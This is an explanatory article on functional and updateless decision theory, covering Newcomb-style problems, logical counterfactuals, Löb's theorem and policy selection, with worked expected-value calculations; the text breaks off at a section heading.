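# Functional and updateless decision theory under logical uncertainty

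## Why an agent's own reasoning is part of the decision problem

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are theories of rational choice for agents that others can predict, copy or simulate. Most decision theory compares physical acts, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. FDT compares the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, taking each output to occur wherever something runs or models that procedure. UDT evaluates responses using the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Both theories grew out of attempts, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, to specify from 2009 onward how an artificial agent should decide. Such an agent has to include its own reasoning among the facts its decision depends on, and it hasn't finished that reasoning when it starts to decide.

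### One computation, run twice

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations.

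Suppose that the twins are two runs of one deterministic program on the same input. Both runs must return the same action, so whoever writes the program is choosing between $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A simple argument for defecting is that it pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. It pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if she cooperates, and $1,000 instead of nothing if she defects. But this argument relies on the two cells of the payoff table in which the twins act differently, and the program cannot produce either of them.

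Soares and Fallenstein (2014) acknowledge in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that many decision theorists consider it rational to defect against a perfect copy in the prisoner's dilemma. They agree that someone who can rewrite one copy after the copying and before the game should make that copy defect, but they hold that someone writing the program both copies will run should not make it defect. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the agent is choosing one copy's act or the output of the program that both copies run.

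The problem doesn't require exact copies either. Let m be the probability that the twin's act matches the agent's, whichever act the agent chooses. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000m dollars, and defecting is worth 1,000m + 1,001,000(1 − m). Cooperating is worth more when m exceeds 0.5005. At a match rate of 90%, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting is worth $101,000. The calculation assumes that the match would hold under either choice, which a committed defector will deny.

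### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Robert Nozick published the best-known puzzle of this kind, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has made her prediction and left. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as the twin dilemma. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to cooperating, and the predictor's model of the agent corresponds to the twin.

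The two standard theories disagree here. Both take a weighted average of how good the outcomes are, and they differ only in the weights. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a for an act, s for a state of the world, o[a, s] for the outcome they produce together, u for the agent's utility function and P for its probabilities.

Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act that, once you learn you did it, gives the highest expected utility.

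U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(o[a, s])

Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation.

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(o[a, s])

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and requires a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To compute do(a), the agent cuts every arrow that leads into the node for its act, sets that node to a, and recalculates the probabilities of whatever lies downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

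In Newcomb's problem, box B is 99% likely to be full given that you one-box and 1% likely given that you two-box. An EDT agent therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, and takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot affect what is in box B. If the box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the CDT agent takes both boxes whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

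EDT has a problem too. It relies on conditional probabilities, which reflect every correlation between act and outcome, including those that are no guide to action. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rational agent who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If you learn that she took the $1, you should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. That does not make taking the $1 a good idea, since it would ordinarily leave her $99 worse off. Soares and Levinstein fault EDT for counting spurious correlations and CDT for ignoring relevant ones, such as the correlation between twins.

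### What if the program did something else?

Both formulas compare several acts. For a designer, this is already a difficulty.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an agent that is part of its environment with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game, so they can treat it as a function from button presses to images and look for the input with the best result. The embedded agent has no such function, because its action is itself a fact about the environment and only one action ever happens.

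The problem is clearest in a fully deterministic setting. Suppose that program A, run on a description of Newcomb's problem, returns "one-box". To justify that choice, A had to consider what would have happened if it had returned "two-box". But A returns "one-box" on that input as a matter of logic, so the supposition that it returns something else is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336". Ordinary logic doesn't help A reason about this supposition, because a false premise implies every conclusion. "If A returned 'two-box', the agent would get nothing" is true as a plain logical conditional, but it would also be true with "a billion dollars" in place of "nothing".

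A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would be true if a fixed computation had given an output it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an agent could avoid logical counterfactuals by imagining that it ran a different program, and find that this gains nothing. The predictor studied A, the program the agent actually runs. To keep the prediction consistent with the act, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicted A predicted as if A had behaved differently, which again requires a logical counterfactual about A.

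In EDT the same difficulty shows up as a division by zero. The probability of an outcome o given an act a is

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it will not do a, then P(a) = 0. P(o and a) is also 0, because "o and a" cannot be more probable than a. The conditional probability P(o | a) = P(o and a)/P(a) is then 0/0, which is undefined. A program that can read its own source code may become certain that it will not do a just by working out what it is going to do.

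One of the two obvious repairs is to leave out any act with probability zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they state EDT. An agent that starts out certain that it will two-box then has only two-boxing to consider, so it two-boxes and its certainty turns out to be accurate. The same happens with an agent that starts out certain that it will one-box, and neither agent chooses by comparing the two acts. Such an agent might do anything if its starting beliefs are extreme enough, as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977.

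The other repair is to add a little uncertainty, so that no act has probability zero and the division is always defined. Soares and Fallenstein answer with the example of an agent that will almost certainly take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, its hardware is probably damaged, and it would pay a lot to have someone reset it. The best action therefore looks bad, because its expected utility is calculated for a machine that is probably broken.

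CDT avoids the division because do(a) sets the act directly. But it needs a graph in which the agent's act is a single node, and an accurate description of a computer contains transistors, with no node labelled "decision". Setting the act directly also cuts it off from its causes, so CDT treats the twin's act as independent of the agent's.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical uncertainty, which some researchers call computational uncertainty, is uncertainty about what a known computation or set of axioms implies. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the question of what the 10^100th digit of pi is. The definition of pi determines the answer, but no computer can calculate that far. Since five of the ten digits are even, a probability of one half that this digit is even seems sensible.

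Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. The laws of probability require that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X, so the claim must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The probability must therefore be 0 or 1, and the same is true for a claim about the parity of a distant digit. A usable theory has to relax these laws for a reasoner that has not finished its calculations. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016) does so, and learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit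 is a 7" when n is large and the digits are hard to predict.

Yudkowsky (2009) connects this to the twins with an example in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to multiply 123 by 456, and you know the exact starting state of each. By the usual rules for causal graphs, once you know all the causes of two separate events, learning about one should teach you nothing more about the other. Yet if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you conclude that the Venus calculator does too, because both displays depend on the product, which you were unsure of. Yudkowsky proposed giving the product its own node in the graph.

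The decision procedure corresponds to the multiplication, and the two prisoners correspond to the displays. Before the agent finishes deliberating, it is unsure what it will do, just as it might be unsure of a product. It can therefore give each option a probability strictly between 0 and 1 without imagining any cosmic rays. This works only until the calculation is complete, and the probabilities alone do not determine what else would differ if the procedure had a different output.

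### Proofs, self-reference and Löb's theorem

An agent needs a language to reason about its own program. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers that covers zero, successor (the next number), addition, multiplication and induction. A formal proof in PA is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can therefore check any proof, and can search for proofs by checking every possible text in order of length.

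PA is a theory of numbers, but Kurt Gödel's coding scheme assigns a number to every formula, and programs and proofs can have numbers too. Sentences of arithmetic can therefore express "program A returns 1" and "P is provable", which logicians write as □P. Whenever a program halts, PA proves what it returns.

A program can also refer to its own source code through a technique called quining. The program stores a template with a gap in it and fills the gap with a quotation of the template. This produces the program's full text without an endless regress of copies inside copies. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that the technique works for any computation on the text. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on quining to let an agent name the output of its own procedure before it knows what that output is. Sentences can refer to themselves in a similar way. The diagonal lemma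 states that for any property of sentences that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "this very sentence has the property".

Gödel used a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and showed that if PA is consistent it cannot prove that sentence. In 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Leon Henkin posed a question that Gödel's results had inspired: what about a sentence that asserts its own provability? Martin Löb's answer in 1955 was that PA does prove it, and he derived this from a general theorem. If a theory such as PA proves "if P is provable then P", it proves P. In symbols:

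□(□P → P) → □P

This is stranger than it looks. One would expect PA to endorse "if P is provable then P" for every P, since that only expresses trust in its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a statement only when it already proves P. The argument is short:

1. By the diagonal lemma, take a sentence Q that PA proves equivalent to "if Q is provable then P".
2. A proof of Q would yield a proof of "□Q → P". It would also yield a proof of □Q, because PA can verify its own proofs. Together these give a proof of P. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □Q → □P.
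3. By assumption PA proves □P → P. Hence it proves □Q → P.
4. But "□Q → P" is equivalent to Q. So PA proves Q, therefore □Q, and therefore P.

An agent that acts on proofs can supply the premise of Löb's theorem through its own code. Consider a program that searches for a PA proof of the sentence "this program returns 1", with no time limit, and returns 1 if it finds one. PA proves from the code that if the sentence is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the sentence. The search succeeds and the program returns 1, although nothing in the code favours 1 except the search for a proof that the program returns it. Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, treats the theorem as the basic example of what happens when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

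### From timeless to functional decision theory

By the summer of 2009 Yudkowsky had a "timeless decision theory" but had published little of it. On 13 August Wei Dai, who saw little hope that the details would appear soon, posted an alternative on the discussion site LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which was the first statement of what became UDT. Six days later, in *Ingredients*, Yudkowsky advised choosing as though one controls the output of the abstract computation one implements, in all its instances. In September, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov (2009) replaced the coin toss in an existing puzzle with the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi, which put logical uncertainty inside the decision problem. The two theories had similar aims, but LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) traces the timeless theory's method to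 CDT and UDT's to EDT. During the 2010s researchers built small agents that choose by searching for proofs, and in February 2015 Benja Fallenstein posted an implementation of one such version of UDT. The two FDT papers appeared in 2017, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published a later version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2020. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and credit philosophers such as David Gauthier, Spohn and Christopher Meacham with related ideas.

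### What the designer has to settle

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. You have your own source code S and a string X that holds all your memories and sensory data, and you must choose an output Y. The question is what S should be, so "run S" doesn't answer it.

The designer must first specify what S chooses among, which could be a single physical act, the output of a decision function on the present input, or a policy that assigns an action to every possible observation. The designer must then specify how S evaluates each candidate. S might change a node in a graph and trace the effects, search for proofs of what each option implies, or assign probabilities to mathematical claims about the consequences. Dai left this step to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

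Any of these methods will leave some mathematical questions unresolved when S has to act, so the designer needs a rule for deciding without the answers. The rule must also determine whether S should use each new mathematical result as it arrives or sometimes keep to what it would have committed to before learning it.

The designer must still check that S decides well, and testing alone is a weak way to do so. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They conclude that designers need a theoretical account of why an algorithm will choose well in unforeseen situations. A designer can also ask whether S would keep its own decision rule if it could rewrite it. When S does badly on a problem, the designer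 has to judge whether the fault lies in S or in the problem.

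## Choosing a policy instead of a single action

The simplest design for S waits for an input and then looks for the best response. The alternative is to choose a whole policy, then take the action it assigns to the actual observation. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* points out that the two methods produce the same behaviour in ordinary problems. They can differ when someone else's actions depend on what the agent would do in a situation it may never face.

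### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Demski, Hsia and Rapoport restate it with smaller sums in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Omega, a being who predicts the agent perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done after heads, and gives it $100 if it would have paid and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this, the coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

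By the prior, a policy of paying after heads is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that has conditioned on heads is no longer comparing those two numbers. It can lose $10 or keep it, so it keeps it, whether it follows CDT or EDT. A UDT agent goes by the $45 and pays.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If the prediction is right with probability q for either policy, the paying policy has an expected value of 50q − 5 dollars and the refusing policy 50(1 − q) dollars, so paying is better whenever q is above 0.55.

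In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the problem as a short program that takes the coin as its input. On heads, the program calls S and subtracts the money if S returns "give". On tails, it calls a prediction function that takes S's code as one of its inputs. S has preferences about both runs, so even when it receives "heads", it evaluates how both would turn out if it returned "give". The outcome of the tails run depends on how well the prediction function predicts S's output.

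CDT and EDT agents will commit to paying if they get the chance early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory* works out how early, assuming that Omega predicts the agent by scanning it. A CDT agent will bind itself to pay before the scan, because its commitment then affects what the scan detects, but it will decline to do so between the scan and the toss. An EDT agent will bind itself at any time until it sees the coin, provided it thinks its decision correlates with Omega's prediction. Both refuse to pay once they have seen heads, so each has reason to bind its later self. However, either agent may still pay after updating if it suspects that it may be the simulation inside Omega's prediction.

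### The formulas for UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues write O for the set of possible observations, which include memories, and A_o for the actions available after observation o. The agent's actual policy is π*, so π*(o) is what it does in response to o. The prior is p, the agent's utility is u, and E_p is the expected value under p. "Argmax" means the option that makes the expression after it largest.

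An EDT agent that has observed o conditions on the observation as well as the action:

argmax over a in A_o of E_p(u | a, o)

UDT 1.0 leaves the observation out:

π*(o) = argmax over a in A_o of E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

The condition "π*(o) = a" means "my policy responds to o with a", whether or not o has happened. In counterfactual mugging, the probability of tails stays at one half when the agent supposes that its policy is to pay on heads, so the calculation still includes the $100.

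π* appears on both sides of the formula, but quining resolves this apparent circularity, provided the agent hasn't yet worked out what it will do.

A more explicit version is due to McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent cares about a list of programs, and E stands for one way that all of them might run. A function M(X, Y, E), which stands for Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition", returns the probability that they would run in that way if the agent answered input X with output Y. The value of Y is then

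EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where U(E) is the utility of those runs.

UDT 1.1 differs in what it maximises over. With Π as the set of all policies, it is

π* = argmax over π in Π of E_p(u | π* = π).

This calculation doesn't depend on what the agent has observed, so the agent can do it once, store the chosen policy, and look up its response to each observation.

### The red and green buttons

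Dai proposed UDT 1.1 in February 2010 after noticing that a UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate the failure with an example. An experimenter asks the agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second request. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixed pair. It knows these payoffs throughout.

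Take the agent at the second request, and let r be the probability, by its prior, that it presses red at the first. Suppose that r stays the same whichever button it considers pressing now. Red is then worth 5r dollars and green 10(1 − r), so the agent presses red when

5r > 10(1 − r), that is, when r > 2/3.

If r is 0.8, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. The same calculation applies at the first request, so an agent that initially expects to press red can press it both times and receive $5, even though pressing green twice would have paid $10.

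The assumption that r stays fixed matters. An agent whose prior treated the two presses as perfectly correlated would compare $10 with $5 and press green. But UDT 1.0 does not guarantee this correlation, because "first request" and "second request" are different observations and the formula optimises the response to one at a time. If the two requests looked identical, a single value of π* would determine both presses, and the agent would choose green.

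*UDT1.01: The Story So Far* (Diffractor, 2024) compares the agent's possible situations to players in a game who all receive the same payoff. Pressing red twice is a Nash equilibrium of that game because neither player can gain by changing only its own move. Players who share a payoff can still settle into an equilibrium that is worse for everyone.

A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies. Green-green is worth $10, red-red is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent chooses green-green. It doesn't need r, because supposing a whole policy fixes both presses.

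The example also works without memory erasure. In a version on the LessWrong wiki, the experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent seeing the other side of the coin chooses differently. The threshold is again 2/3, but the agent now has to coordinate with a response that it may only ever give inside a simulation.

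### What it costs to compare whole policies

Suppose an agent acts n times, choosing among |A| actions each time, and that between actions it makes one of |O| possible observations. A policy needs an entry for every history of observations the agent might have at the moment of acting, and there are roughly |O|^n of these. Diffractor therefore puts the running time of UDT 1.1 at about

|A|^(|O|^n) · T(n),

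where T(n) is the time it takes to evaluate one policy. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent that acts five times has 31 histories to plan for and about 2.1 billion policies. An agent that acts ten times has 1,023 histories and about 9 × 10^307 policies.

No cleverer search avoids this in general. Diffractor notes that for any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes the smallest departure from it. A faster method must assume that the environment is not like this, which gives up some of the generality that made the formula attractive. The problem description also implicitly includes a great deal of information, since the agent needs to know how the environment would respond to every policy it could adopt.

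Demski and colleagues do not think anyone can build a capable agent by settling all its responses in one enormous computation. Real agents have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises. For this reason they prefer to work with UDT 1.0, even though they must then assume that its coordination failures do not occur.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Counterfactual mugging is a hard case because the agent that pays gets nothing back in the world where it pays. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent that pays is clearly better off. An agent is dying in a desert, and Omega will drive it to town if and only if Omega predicts that the agent will hand over $10,000 once it gets there. The agent wakes up safe in town and must decide whether to go to the bank for the money.

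An agent that conditions on being in town gains nothing by paying, because it won't be returned to the desert if it refuses. CDT and EDT agents therefore both refuse, and Omega, predicting this, leaves them in the desert. Let V be the dollar value the agent places on its life, counting death as zero. A UDT agent evaluates policies by its prior, under which the policy of paying in town is worth V − 10,000 and the policy of refusing is worth zero, so it pays if V is greater than 10,000.

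In the hitchhiker problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that would refuse to pay never reaches town, so no refuser there is better off than an agent that pays. In counterfactual mugging, however, a refuser who sees heads ends up $10 richer than a payer who sees heads. Diffractor describes the difference in terms of branches, the different ways events might go. The hitchhiker's willingness to pay makes its own branch more likely, while the mugging victim's payment helps only a branch that it is not in.

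If Omega can make mistakes, some refusers are rescued without paying. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time and V is $1,000,000. The expected value of paying is 0.9 × $990,000 = $891,000, and the expected value of refusing is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000. A rescued refuser does better than a rescued payer, but only 10% of refusers are rescued, compared with 90% of payers.

### Evidential Blackmail

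In these examples, the updateless agent hands over money when asked, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which it refuses and an EDT agent pays.

An artificial agent trades on the stock market. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay on receiving the message, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all of this but doesn't reveal which case holds.

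Suppose the message arrives. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. Yet paying has no influence on whether there was a scandal. The prior gives a very different comparison:

| Policy on receiving the message | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
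| Pay | Message arrives; agent loses $100 million | No message; agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | No message; agent loses nothing | Message arrives; agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The EDT agent's mistake is to compare only agents that receive the message. Among those, agents that pay lose less than agents that refuse, but the comparison ignores that a paying agent receives the message 99.6% of the time and a refusing agent 0.4% of the time. UDT evaluates options by conditioning, much as EDT does, but avoids the mistake here by not conditioning on the message. Diffractor gives a household version with a 1% chance of a $10,000 termite infestation and a demand for $100, in which paying costs $199 in expectation and refusing costs $100.

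CDT agents also refuse to pay in Evidential Blackmail, since paying does not cause the absence of a scandal. They do worse in Counterfactual Blackmail, a companion problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher has written a virus that will crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each, unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher knows this and releases the virus. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the demand. A CDT agent asked in advance to design a trading program would design one that refuses.

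### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

An updateless agent still uses what it observes, since its policy can assign different actions to different observations. In many problems the best policy is the one that ordinary updating would produce. In Dai's example, balls are drawn one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. Averaged over all possible orders of the balls, the best rule is to state the fraction of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red and 3/8 after two reds. The agent can find these Bayesian answers by comparing rules, without conditioning on any draw.

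Demski and colleagues give a general condition. Let φ be the supposition that the agent's policy responds to one particular observation with a certain action. Its expected utility splits into branches, one for each observation o the agent might make:

E_p(u | φ) = Σ_o p(o | φ) · E_p(u | φ, o)

If φ has little effect on either the probability of any branch or the expected utility of the branches where the agent observes something else, then only one term differs between the options, and the agent picks the same action as an updateful agent. In counterfactual mugging, this condition fails because the response to heads changes the value of the tails branch by $100. In Parfit's hitchhiker and the blackmail problems, it fails because the response changes the probability of the observation.

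They then vary counterfactual mugging to show how the same agent can update on one piece of evidence and not on another. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. How the agent should use this evidence depends on how Omega decides whether to award the $100 after tails.

Suppose Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same demonstration flips. If h is the probability of heads given the flips, paying is worth −10h + 100(1 − h), which is positive only when h is below 10/11. The agent has to estimate h as an updateful agent would. After n heads in n flips, h is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the agent pays after eight heads in a row, is indifferent after nine and refuses after ten.

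Suppose instead that after tails Omega awards the $100 with a probability equal to the total prior probability of the flip sequences after which the agent would pay. If a sequence has prior probability w, a policy of paying after it raises the chance of the award by w. Since tails has a prior probability of one half, this is worth 50w dollars, and it costs at most 10w. The agent should therefore pay after every sequence, including a hundred heads in a row. Demski and colleagues conclude that a UDT 1.1 agent acts as though it had updated on a piece of information exactly when Omega's counterfactual reasoning takes that information into account.

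### The coin has already landed

The obvious objection to paying in counterfactual mugging is that the agent knows the coin fell heads. Nesov states the objection forcefully in the original post, which uses $100 and $10,000. Paying will do the agent no good, because the prize was available only if the coin fell tails. Nesov also rules out two other reasons to pay. Omega will never return, so the agent can't gain from a reputation for paying, and the coin falls the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so almost no copy of the agent receives the prize. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly objects that an FDT agent that can see a million dollars in a box treats what it sees as irrelevant, and considers what would be in the box if FDT recommended something else.

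The standard reply appeals to prior commitment. Had the agent heard about the deal before the toss, it would gladly have signed a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing to pay. Under UDT, the agent acts as if it had signed. But in Nesov's story the agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so it never had a chance to sign. One commenter on the post answers that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you had better pay when asked. Another objects that paying now cannot raise the chance of winning a toss that is already over.

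Both commenters are correct, but about different quantities. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that selects policies can never do worse than an updateful agent, because it can always select the policy that imitates one. That is true if "worse" is judged by the prior, but the objector has stopped using that standard. A designer who writes S before the toss doesn't face this dispute, because the paying program is worth $45 and the refusing program is worth nothing. Someone could accept this and still hold that the program acts irrationally when it pays after seeing heads, even though it was wise to build it that way. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* partly accommodates that view by keeping the recommendations but describing them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration that lies outside decision theory.

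Intuitions about whether to pay also depend on the setting. LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem credits Yudkowsky with observing that most people agree to pay if Omega regularly makes such offers. With a fresh coin each time, agents that pay almost certainly end up richer in the actual world than agents that refuse. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) instead describes a case in which Omega returns every week forever and always refers to the same original toss. Judged by the prior, the hundredth payment is as worthwhile as the first, so a UDT agent keeps paying. Demski suspects that many readers who were happy to pay in the first week will feel foolish by then.

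Demski attributes the difficulty to the prior. Whoever poses the problem announces how the coin landed but gives the agent a prior that still assigns each side a probability of one half. A real agent has to get its prior from somewhere, and different priors lead to different choices. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who rewards agents that would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the reward is $100, and let z be the prior probability that the agent meets No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of 45(1 − z) dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 100z dollars, so an updateless agent pays only if z is below 9/29, or about 31%.

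## Evaluating a choice as the output of a function

UDT's formulas compare options by conditioning on a claim about the agent's own policy, but they don't specify how to work out what else would be true if that claim held. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, does this with a graph that contains a node for the output of the agent's decision function. The agent sets that node to each possible output in turn, follows the arrows to see what changes, and picks the output with the best result.

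### Subjunctive dependence

If a calculator on Mars and another on Venus both add 6288 and 1048, they will almost certainly show the same answer, even if their designs differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it.

The calculators don't need a shared history to be subjunctively dependent. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. Not every correlation is a subjunctive dependence, however. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the Parisian buyer had chosen a green one. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the Parisian calculator's answer would have written a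 different answer if the calculator had shown one.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor models the agent, perhaps with a computer simulation or a page of notes. The agent and an accurate model of her are like the two calculators. An FDT agent therefore doesn't imagine her choice changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same.

### The rule, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares state the rule as

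FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed, A is the set of available actions and V is the utility of the outcome. On the right-hand side, "FDT(P, G, x)" names the node that represents the decision function's output on those inputs. The agent needs only this name, which it can construct by quining. In the same notation, CDT maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x), where Act is the agent's physical act and Obs is its observation.

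An agent applies FDT's rule as follows:

1. Draw a graph with a node for the function's output, and draw arrows from it to the agent's own act, the acts of any copies and any predictions based on a model of the agent.
2. Set the node to one of the available actions.
3. Recalculate the probability of everything downstream of the node, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Calculate the expected utility. Repeat for the other actions and take the action with the highest figure.

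Like UDT 1.0, the rule evaluates actions for one observation at a time. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, and that as far as they can tell the two versions differ only in problems with several agents. The problem of the red and green buttons is in effect a multi-agent problem, because the two requests behave like two players. Each response has its own node in the graph, and setting one leaves the other at its prior probability unless the graph connects them.

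In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's node to the agent's act and to the prediction, and another arrow runs from the prediction to box B. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, setting the node to "one-box" makes box B full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "two-box" makes it full with probability 0.01. The two outputs are worth:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

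Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT gets the same figures from the correlation between act and prediction, whereas FDT uses the arrow from the function's output to the prediction. A CDT agent sets the node for its act, which has no arrow to the prediction, so the probability that box B is full doesn't change.

An FDT agent that has reached this point in its reasoning is 99% sure that box B is full, but that isn't a reason to take both boxes. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that its function returns "two-box", and in the graph that makes the box probably empty. Defenders of CDT object that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the act while holding the function's output fixed. They liken it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still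 7336. They add that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of a dominant act, so dominance can't settle the dispute.

### What an observation does

A CDT agent conditions on what it observes, whereas an FDT agent uses its observation to select which node to set. The difference appears in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full.

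Suppose the agent sees the million in box B. It sets the node that represents its response to seeing a full box. Because it has not conditioned on what it sees, it still includes the possibility of an empty box in its calculation. Assume that it would take both boxes if box B were empty. Returning "one-box" is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and returning "two-box" is worth $11,000 as before. The agent therefore takes only box B and leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes, so the predictor usually leaves box B empty for them.

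The wording of the predictor's rule matters. Suppose instead that she filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would in fact take one box. An agent could then make her wrong every time by taking one box when box B is empty and both when it is full. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) attribute the problem to a loop in the graph, since the act determines the prediction and the prediction determines what the agent sees before it acts. They avoid the loop by making predictions depend on the agent's decision rule, which assigns a response to each observation.

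### A predictor and a lesion

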